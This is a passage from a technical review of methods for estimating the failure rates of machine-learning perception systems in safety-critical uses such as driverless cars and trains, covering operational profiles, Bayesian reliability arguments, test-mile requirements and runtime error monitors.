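This makes it practical to write down a large profile, but the profile may still be wrong. Many joint distributions fit the same marginal frequencies, and the algorithm returns the one closest to what the modeller described. In the fog example, the estimated miss rate would depend on the modeller's rule and noise setting. Wiesbrock suggests testing such settings against recorded data. The train model is a demonstration and uses many uniform distributions, including for the positions of signals and road crossings. Its only moving objects are a train and two cars, so it doesn't include how often people are on the track.

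Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the ODD into classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. A class of "people at night" breaks this rule if the detector finds people in light coats but misses people in dark ones. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly apply the rule systematically and advises them to model as finely as they can.

Engineers can draw test scenes at random from the profile and calculate how many they need. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1%, the engineers expect a true rate of about half that, and they accept a 5% chance of error in either direction. They then need about 3,100 scenes according to Wiesbrock's formula, or about 315,000 for a limit of 0.01%. The profile can also serve as a requirements document, because it defines what a customer and a developer mean when they agree on 99.9% accuracy.

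The idea comes from Wiesbrock's work with Jürgen Grossmann, including *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024). A German research project used a rudimentary version to generate scenes for testing a railway object detector. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments, even rough frequencies gave significantly better results than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions regardless of how common they are. The full method has not yet been tried in detail on a concrete AI system.

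### Dividing the input space into cells

An ontology describes a scene in terms such as fog and curvature, but a classifier receives only numbers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore divided the space of possible inputs into small cells. They estimated how often an input falls into each cell and how often the classifier errs there. Multiplying the two estimates for each cell and adding the results gives the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), the chance that the classifier errs on an input drawn at random from the operational profile. Dong and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, extended the method and tried it on robots.

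Cells are useful because a classifier can be right about one image and wrong about an almost identical one. A test set may contain only the image it gets right. Engineers can include the nearby errors by testing many small variations of that image.

The running example comes from a Siemens Mobility challenge. Each input is a point in a square, given by two numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier must label it red or green. If the points stood for traffic lights, labelling a red light green would be dangerous.

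All inputs in a cell need to have the same true label, so the cells must be smaller than the gap between red and green points. Zhao and colleagues estimated from the data that a width of 0.004 was small enough, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The cells were weighted using kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill on every recorded point and adds up the hills. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, approximates the probability that the next input falls there. This works only if the recorded points represent actual use. Developers often collect equal amounts of training data for each class, and they would then need other recordings, for example from simulations or earlier products. These recordings don't need labels, so they are cheaper to obtain.

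Next, Zhao and colleagues drew random points within each cell and counted the classifier's errors. If all the labelled points in a cell had the same label, they applied that label to the whole cell. If the labels differed, they assumed that the classifier always fails there. For cells with no labelled points, they treated the label the classifier predicted most often as the correct one.

The last step adds up the results:

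pmi = Σ w(i) × e(i),

where w(i) is the weight of cell i and e(i) is its error rate. A similar formula combines the variances of the weights and error rates to give an upper confidence bound. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens points, two other artificial sets of points, and two standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photos of ten kinds of object.

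| Task | Ordinary test error | Error averaged equally over cells | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For the Siemens points, errors occur mostly near the border between red and green, where inputs are also most common. Weighting is meant to capture this overlap, which makes the pmi higher than the equally weighted average.

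The differences between the pmi and the ordinary test error are harder to accept. Zhao and colleagues point out that the test error is also an estimate of the pmi if the test set represents actual use. Yet the pmi is lower than the test error for all three sets of points, and almost ten times lower for the sparse set. They attribute this to the classifiers' robustness to small changes. The voting in empty cells is another likely cause. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its own vote makes the wrong label count as correct, and the cell appears to have no errors. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse points, which leave more cells empty, and smallest for the dense ones.

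For the images, the pmi is higher than the test error, and for CIFAR-10 it is almost three times as high. The extra test inputs are images with random pixel changes, which can mislead classifiers but may rarely occur in use. Dong and colleagues accept that the variations within a cell should ideally reflect natural ones, such as changes in lighting, but for simplicity they treat all inputs in a cell as equally likely.

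The confidence bounds are also doubtful. For the Siemens points, both papers list an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. A variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002, so the bound should be about 0.88%. The published bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Even then, the calculation assumes that the errors in the weights are independent. Each hill in the density estimate covers thousands of neighbouring cells, so their weights tend to be too high or too low together. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to justify but keep it because it simplifies the mathematics. Without it, the bound would probably be wider.

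Images also have far too many cells. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ combinations. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each digit to eight numbers, and each CIFAR-10 photo to 16. They estimated the frequencies in this smaller space and tested only the most common cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. For the rest, they suggest assuming either an average error rate or the worst case. If the tested cells covered 99% of use, assuming the worst case would add one percentage point to the pmi, which is too much for most safety-critical uses.

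Dong and colleagues instead take a random sample of recorded images, test the surroundings of each, and weight each result by the estimated density at that image. This appears to count the profile twice. If the recordings represent actual use, a random sample contains common and rare images in the right proportions, and the weights give the common ones extra influence. In that case, a plain average would be a better estimate. On MNIST, the weighted error was much lower than the plain average. The sample also leaves out any kind of image that is missing from the recordings.

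Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and other equipment, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of road sign. They used a fault tree to link the underwater robot's misclassifications to a loss of safe distance from the equipment. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on deliberately altered images, lowered the underwater robot's pmi. It reduced the wheeled robot's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. A metric that combines accuracy and robustness can show this trade-off, whereas adversarial training would look better on a robustness score alone.

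The case studies did not compare the pmi with a safety target or with failures in operation. Dong and colleagues proposed basing the underwater robot's target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but expected a lack of statistics to make this difficult. For now, the pmi is more useful for comparing versions of a classifier than for predicting how often one will fail.

### Splitting the ODD into situations

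A carmaker can record the weather and the time of day, even though it can't test every cell of an image space. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, each a combination of such conditions. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations. The method keeps a running count of successes and failures for each situation. These can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which a detector runs in a car without affecting how it drives.

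For a situation with n people, of whom the detector found h, the estimates are

expected recall = (h + 1) / (n + 2) and uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2).

With no data, the expected recall is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As data accumulates, the expected recall approaches the measured recall and the uncertainty approaches zero. In a simulation with known failure rates in eight situations, the estimates converged on the true values over 5,000 cycles, but those for rare situations remained more uncertain.

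Herd and colleagues then tested YOLOv12, an object detector, on 10,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K, which has labels for weather and time of day. The table gives some of the results for detecting people.

| Situation | People | Found | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
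| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. If these cases are independent, its true recall in those conditions could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, and even 45% is far below the pooled recall. The pooled recall barely reflects this problem because fewer than one person in a thousand appeared in those conditions. Missing all 22 would have lowered it by only 0.02 percentage points. Herd and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could restrict driving in such conditions, or test more in them first.

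CUBICS can also combine the situations into one estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. For people, the combined estimate has the same mean as the pooled one, 65.3%, but about 21 times the uncertainty (0.00174 instead of 0.000081). For bikes, cars and trucks, the ratio is between 15 and 25. By the formula above, an uncertainty of 0.00174 corresponds to about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. This makes the 95% interval about five times as wide, increasing it from about ±0.6 percentage points to about ±2.8.

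The means agree because the frequencies came from the same images as the recall. An estimate for a particular city would need that city's frequencies. Herd and colleagues argue that the pooled estimate is overconfident because some situations have little data and their frequencies are only estimates. This is a good reason for caution if the mix of situations may change. But if the images were a random sample of future driving, they would contain each situation in roughly the right proportion, so the pooled interval would already be wide enough. Herd and colleagues did not check either interval against later drives, so it is unclear whether 21 times is the right amount of extra uncertainty.

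The estimates for single situations are probably more valuable than the combined one because they show where a detector is weak and where nobody has tested it enough to know. In the test images, a truck appeared in fog at night only once, and the detector missed it. Ordinary recall would be 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. The 33% means little, but the high uncertainty correctly shows that the situation is almost untested.

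### Unknown profiles, drift and rare conditions

Errors in a profile matter more when failure rates differ widely between conditions. If a share of use moves from one condition to another, the overall failure rate changes by that share times the difference between the two failure rates. Moving 10% of the German photos from cats to dogs would lower accuracy by one percentage point.

Safety-critical systems can be much more sensitive to how often each condition occurs. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses in normal weather and once in a hundred in freezing fog. If freezing fog accounts for 0.01% of use, the overall rate is about two failures in a million. If it accounts for 0.1%, the rate is about 11 in a million. Regional weather records could easily be wrong by that much for a particular road or railway line. An engineer with a strict limit to meet should therefore calculate the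 failure rate for every plausible profile, as the National Academies recommend, and use the worst result.

Profiles also change over time, for example when a taxi company extends its service into the night. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile continuously while the system operates and adding a method to detect sudden changes. This is feasible because counting conditions does not require labelling the correct answers.

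Failure rates can drift as well, and detecting that does require correct answers. CUBICS gives old and new evidence equal weight. Suppose a detector has found 95% of 10,000 people when a scratched lens lowers its recall to 80%. After another 1,000 people, the estimate would still be 93.6%. Herd and colleagues plan to discount older evidence in future versions, which would make the estimate respond faster but base it on less data.

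Mislabelled conditions are a particular problem for rare situations. Herd and colleagues relabelled clear-day results as coming from snowy nights and foggy dawns, and concluded that mislabelling mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not produce falsely precise estimates. Their own formulas suggest that it can produce them for the rarest situations. If 1% of the people seen on clear days were recorded under fog at dawn or dusk, they would outnumber the 22 genuine cases by almost two to one. The expected recall in fog would rise from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

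This could happen even if no result were mislabelled. When a car is unsure which situation it is in, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If a sensor always gave fog at dawn a 1% probability on clear days, the effect would be the same as mislabelling 1% of the results. For rare situations, it would be safer to count only cases that a person has checked.

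No profile covers conditions that nobody thought to list. The combined estimate in CUBICS assumes that the list of situations is complete, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for any others. A longer list helps, but ten conditions with four values each already produce more than a million situations, most of which would have no data. Finer divisions make the failure rate within each situation more uniform, as Wiesbrock's rule requires, but leave fewer cases for estimating it. To reduce this problem, Herd and colleagues propose hierarchical models, which could use evidence from similar situations to estimate each rate. For unlisted conditions, engineers can reserve part of the profile and assume a high failure rate there, or add a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs.

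An average can also meet its limit while one group of people bears nearly all the risk. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. Its detector misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although people with dark skin face 200 times the risk. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately. The profile then gives the mix of weather, places and times in which the train meets people from that group.

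Separate limits also make sense for conditions that are rare but dangerous. Testers can include more of these cases than would come up by chance, then correct for the frequencies afterwards. Among 10,000 people drawn at random from the BDD100K test images, about nine would be in fog at dawn or dusk. A test aimed at fog could include 2,000 such people and still weight each condition correctly in the overall estimate.

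Frequencies do not measure how much harm a failure does, and both pmi and CUBICS count every miss equally. The National Academies' formula includes a factor for harm, and the criticality scores in the previous section could help estimate it. Showing that a detector meets Wiesbrock's limit of one miss in 100 million for each group would also require vastly more cases than any of these studies had.

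## How much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

To support Wiesbrock's limit of one miss in 100 million by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million encounters without a miss. The calculation behind this figure is short and works for any system whose failures engineers can count.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want to show that the failure rate is below p make n large enough that a system with a rate of p would probably have failed by then. At 95% confidence, they accept a 5% chance that such a system passes:

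(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁴ per trial takes 29,956 failure-free trials. At 99% confidence, it takes about 46,000. If one failure occurs, the number for 95% confidence rises to about 47,000, and with two failures it is about 63,000. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of 10⁻⁴ for a secondary protection system, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). Such a system acts only when the reactor needs it, so engineers can simulate tens of thousands of demands. Testing against aviation's strictest limit, one failure in a billion hours, would take three billion failure-free hours for 95%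 confidence, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

A system that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need a system with a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing.

The probability that a system meets the limit depends partly on how likely that was before the test. A result at 95% confidence therefore does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

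### The RAND study of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this rule to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test would take 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

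Kalra and Paddock expected some deaths to occur, which greatly increases the number of miles needed. If the cars' fatality rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

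The human benchmark is also uncertain. The human rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and it includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. In a mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns against comparing cars that operate in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk conditions.

Larger fleets now make the 12.5 years of testing less of an obstacle. Waymo's robotaxis were open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). At RAND's assumed pace, 2,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But if the cars are already carrying passengers, the company gets this evidence only after deciding to deploy them.

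### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it on the road, and Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it to a posterior after the test. If the test produces few or no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify the prior's exact shape.

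Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), introduced by Bishop and colleagues in 2011, requires an assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this belief, and the assessor reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test.

This is easier than it sounds, because the worst prior has a simple form. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved that it contains only two possible failure rates. After a test without failures, the lowest confidence that the rate is below p is

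θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where ε is the developers' target and θ the prior confidence that they have met it. All the good systems have a failure rate of exactly ε, which makes them as likely to fail the test as the stated belief allows. All the bad ones are just above p, which makes them as likely as possible to pass.

With a limit of 10⁻⁴, a target of 10⁻⁵ and a prior confidence of 90%, we can picture 1,000 systems, of which 900 fail on average once in 100,000 trials and 100 fail slightly more than once in 10,000. After 8,300 trials, about 828 of the 900 and 44 of the 100 would have had no failures. A system with no failures then has a probability of 828/872, or 95%, of meeting the target.

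| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| None stated (3/p rule) | 30,000 |

Zhao and colleagues set a target that driverless cars be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars met this target would need 69 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was 10% confident would need 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that strong prior confidence could make the testing feasible.

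However, the saving comes from the prior. With a prior confidence of 90%, the test only has to reduce the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. Simulations and the record of similar systems could also support the prior. Dong and colleagues propose using their pmi estimates as prior knowledge about the ML component, but this would carry the doubts about those estimates into the safety claim.

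CBI also cannot support a limit stricter than the target. The assessor's belief is consistent with every good system being exactly at the target, and no number of successes can rule this out.

A single failure greatly increases the testing needed. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the formula gives about 186 million miles if nobody dies. Zhao and colleagues calculated that one death would raise this to 3.88 billion, because the worst prior changes. In the new worst prior, the good systems cause one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. Such a system would hardly ever have caused the death, so the death is strong evidence of a bad system.

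### One failure and its type

Logs often record that a system failed but not how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how much this matters for a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor's failure rate is the sum of its rates of missed dangers and false alarms. In their example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that this sum is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision.

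If the monitor never fails in testing, distinguishing misses from false alarms makes no difference, because the probability of n correct decisions is (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)ⁿ, which depends only on the sum of the two rates.

Suppose the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. The assessor can then claim, with 95% confidence, a limit less than 1% above the target. If the monitor fails on the next decision, confidence drops, and the number of further successes needed to restore it depends on what the assessor knows.

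| What the assessor knows | Further successes needed |
|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | About 9 × 10⁹ |
| The type of failure, and that each error rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |
| The type of failure, and only a minimum for the sum of the two rates | No number is enough |

In the first case, a good monitor at its target rate would have failed almost 100 times in that many decisions. One failure is therefore not surprising, and a good monitor is almost as likely to produce it as a monitor whose failure rate is just above the limit.

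In the second case, suppose the failure was a false alarm. The assessor cannot rule out either a good monitor whose errors are nearly all missed dangers, with only one false alarm in 10¹⁵ decisions, or a bad monitor whose errors are nearly all false alarms. The bad monitor is about 110,000 times as likely to have produced this failure. Further successes must offset that factor, but each one changes the odds by less than one part in a trillion because the two monitors' overall failure rates are so close.

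In the third case, the good monitor might be unable to raise a false alarm. If so, a single false alarm shows that the monitor being tested is not the good one, so the lowest possible confidence is zero no matter how long it works correctly afterwards.

The first two cases differ a thousandfold because the limit is almost the same as the target. If the limit were 100 times the target, the same formulas would give roughly 1.5 billion further successes if the type is known and 1.4 billion if it is not. The third result does not depend on the limit. An assessor who gets it needs evidence about each type of error, such as earlier tests in which similar monitors made both types.

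Salako and Muhammad also show that a calculation can be too optimistic even when it uses the worst prior. An assessor who ignores failure types finds the worst case for the pooled failures, which can be much better than the worst case for a particular type. If the logs do not record the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two misses, two false alarms, or one of each.

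The type can be hard to determine. When a monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to simulate it. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the numbers are only illustrative, and they are measured in decisions rather than miles. At ten decisions a second, one car would need more than 30,000 years to make 10¹³ decisions.

### When more successes lower confidence

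So far, every calculation has assumed independent trials. Salako and Zhao use a model with one more number, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals the failure rate, the trials are independent. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. The runs start only a tenth as often as independent failures would, so engineers need about ten times as many trials to see one:

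n ≈ 3 / [p × (1 − λ)].

A pedestrian detector that loses people for 30 frames at a time would need 30 times as many frames.

In practice, nobody knows λ. In Salako and Zhao's method, the assessor states a probability that the trials are positively correlated and again looks for the worst prior. In this prior, the correlated systems are all bad, with a λ of 1, so every trial repeats the result of the first. A system whose chance of failure per trial is slightly above 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

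The table shows the lowest confidence that the system meets the limit when this doubt is included in the earlier example. That example has a limit of 10⁻⁴ and a 90% prior belief that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵.

| Failure-free trials | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 91.6% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
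| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 38% | 11% |

With a 5% doubt about the test, confidence never reaches 95%. It peaks at about 93%, then falls as the failure-free run becomes implausibly long. A system that fails once in 100,000 trials would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500,000 without a failure. A run that long more likely means that the test cannot reveal failures, perhaps because the cases are too easy or the software that checks the results overlooks errors.

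Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a situation in which confidence does not collapse. A nuclear protection system may be simple enough to contain no faults. If the assessor gives this a substantial probability, they no longer have reason to be suspicious of a perfect test record, and their confidence rises to a ceiling. Salako and Zhao do not expect the same of driverless cars, which depend on imperfect machine learning.

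The other situation is a test with a few isolated failures, which can justify more confidence than a failure-free test if both are long. A failure followed by successes proves that the trials do not all repeat the first result, so confidence can eventually approach certainty. Reaching that point takes more testing, and more still if the failures are consecutive.

A λ of 1 is an extreme assumption, and the real effect will usually be milder. Still, a team that has seen no failures should check that its test can detect them before running more trials. It could insert cases the system is known to get wrong, or have people review a sample of the results.

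### Ways to need less road testing

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies. Each reduces the driving needed but adds an assumption.

Importance sampling is the general method behind testing extra cases in rare conditions, such as fog, and correcting for their frequency. If situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is

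(1/n) × Σ fail(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where the sum runs over the n test cases and fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the limit is one failure in a million encounters with other cars, and engineers believe that failures happen only when a car cuts in sharply, which occurs once in 10,000 encounters. The limit then allows a 1% failure rate in sharp cut-ins. By the 3/p rule, 300 sharp cut-ins without a failure are enough, instead of three million encounters of all kinds.

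The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the system also fails once in 100,000 ordinary encounters, it exceeds the limit tenfold, and a test with only a few hundred ordinary encounters would almost certainly not reveal those failures. The engineers also need to know accurately how often cut-ins occur. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need a validated model of traffic.

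Scenario tests put a car through representative or difficult situations. They are good at finding faults, but estimating a failure rate from the pass rate requires an operational profile and scenarios that represent others of their kind. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that scenario testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop and estimating how much risk remains.

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. The simulated total is over 36 times RAND's 275 million, but it counts in full only if the car fails in the simulator whenever it would fail on the road. If an assessor sees a 5% chance that the car exceeds the limit because of something the simulator leaves out, such as the way wet leaves reflect laser light, no number of simulated miles can reduce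 that 5%.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the circular problem that staged deployment addresses. Only large-scale use can provide enough evidence that the cars are safe, but a company should have good evidence before it begins such use. The paper proposes combining validation and sound engineering with feedback after deployment and a strong safety culture.

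Bishop and colleagues developed a version based on CBI, which they call confidence bootstrapping. A small fleet starts first, and its safe operation justifies a slightly larger one. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car is so safe that a death is very unlikely during the whole trial. Before the trial, the worst case is a 10% chance of a death. Once the fleet has driven some distance without one, the chance of a death over the same distance again is at most 2.6%, whatever the car's failure rate if it is less safe than the assessor believes. This is because a very dangerous car would probably have killed someone already, while a slightly dangerous one probably won't do so soon.

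The worst prior for this calculation differs from the worst prior for a limit on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that no prior is the worst for every question, and that reusing one question's worst prior for another makes the result too optimistic. Staged deployment also relies on later conditions resembling earlier ones, and it exposes passengers and other road users to the remaining risk while the evidence accumulates.

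### Whether a software update resets the count

Strictly speaking, an updated system is a new one, because retraining a network can change its response to any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly. If every version had to drive 275 million miles without a death, a company with monthly updates would need about 15,000 cars driving day and night to finish testing each version before the next one replaced it.

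Counting all the old miles would be just as hard to defend. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. Regulators in several fields accept that a new system should be no worse than the existing one, but this principle does not determine how much the old evidence should count.

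Zhao and colleagues calculate its value from the assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was initially 90% confident that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. The table shows how far the new version must drive without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

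| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version has to drive much further than the 69 million miles the old one needed, because the assessor had a strong prior belief about the old version but knows about the new one only through the comparison. If the same engineering evidence applies to the new version, the assessor should use it directly.

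More miles with the old version can even make the task harder. An extremely long record suggests that the old version is exceptionally safe, which makes it more plausible that the new one is worse.

The same reasoning applies when an unchanged car moves to another city or season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven through the winter and continues into the summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these conditions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. That figure is only approximate, because they report 84.4% confidence for 200 summer scenarios without any winter evidence, while their own assumptions allow at most 82.7%. They leave software updates to future work.

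The result therefore depends on how an assessor justifies 99% confidence in a new version. One argument is that a simple safety subsystem, which the update does not change, prevents most accidents. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to treat the failure rate as roughly constant while the ML software changes. The argument is weaker if the new software makes mistakes that the subsystem was not designed to catch.

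Engineers could also run the new version on recorded drives and compare its decisions with the old version's, which requires no new driving or labels. If the two made identical decisions over 300 million representative miles, the 3/p rule would bound the rate of differences at one per 100 million miles, and nearly all the old evidence would still apply. This could work for a small correction to the code. A retrained network will usually differ from its predecessor much more often, and engineers would then have to work out which differences are dangerous.

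## Measuring a model together with its runtime monitor

A model that makes many errors can still be part of a safe system if another component catches the errors before they do harm. A runtime monitor is a separate check that accepts or rejects each of the model's outputs while the system is running. After a rejection, the system uses a fallback, such as braking, relying on another sensor or handing control to a pilot.

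If a detector misreads one camera frame in ten and its monitor rejects 95% of those frames, only one frame in 200 reaches the planner with an error. The detector's recall does not reflect this reduction. The monitor's recall is not enough either, because a monitor that rejected every frame would catch every error but prevent the car from moving.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many researchers build monitors to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ from the data used to train the model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a model may get an unfamiliar image right and an ordinary one wrong. They call the inputs a model gets right its scope, and want researchers to judge monitors by how well they reject inputs outside it.

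One of the tested networks sorts small photos into ten classes. It classifies 93.7% of ordinary test photos correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened photo would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught, and accept all the errors on ordinary photos.

The team also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on 27 sets of unusual images and two types of network. Some sets showed objects that the network had not been trained to recognize, so its answers were necessarily wrong. The perfect detector's median recall for errors was below 0.93 even on these sets, because it accepted every error on familiar images. On images with altered lighting, blur or deliberate tampering, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

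The figure of 0.93 is higher than it would be in most real uses, because unusual images are much more common in these tests. Suppose a network gets 6.3% of ordinary photos and all photos of unknown objects wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors if half the photos show unknown objects, but only 14% if 1% of them do.

The best-scoring monitor can also depend on whether monitors are scored on detecting the networks' errors or unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images. Among six published monitors, Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images. A developer who chose by out-of-distribution scores could therefore pick a monitor that catches fewer errors.

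### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Members of the same group proposed three measures for a model and monitor together. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start with two "returns" for each prediction. The safety return, S, adds up how safe the system's situation is at each moment from the prediction to the end of the trip. The mission return, M, does the same for progress towards the goal. The measures average the differences between returns over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use:

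Safety gain = average of [S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)]

Residual hazard = average of [S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)]

Availability cost = average of [M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)]

When we add the first two, the term for the monitored model cancels out:

Safety gain + residual hazard = average of [S(perfect model) − S(model alone)].

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored model, which no monitor can change. Any two monitors tested with the same model on the same inputs therefore have the same sum.

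Evaluators can rarely calculate all the consequences of a prediction, so they approximate the returns. In the simplest version, accepting a wrong answer reduces the safety return by one unit, rejecting a correct answer reduces the mission return by one unit, and other outcomes reduce neither. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs for which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer, residual hazard is the share for which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share for which the model is correct and the monitor rejects.

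Suppose a detector processes 200 foggy images and 800 clear ones. It gets 60 of the foggy images and 40 of the clear ones wrong. Monitor A rejects every foggy image and accepts the rest. Monitor B checks for signs of error and rejects 65 foggy images, of which the detector got 48 wrong, and 35 clear images, of which it got 22 wrong.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of foggy images rejected | 100% | 33% |
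| Errors rejected | 60 | 70 |
| Correct answers rejected | 140 | 30 |
| Safety gain | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Residual hazard | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Availability cost | 0.14 | 0.03 |

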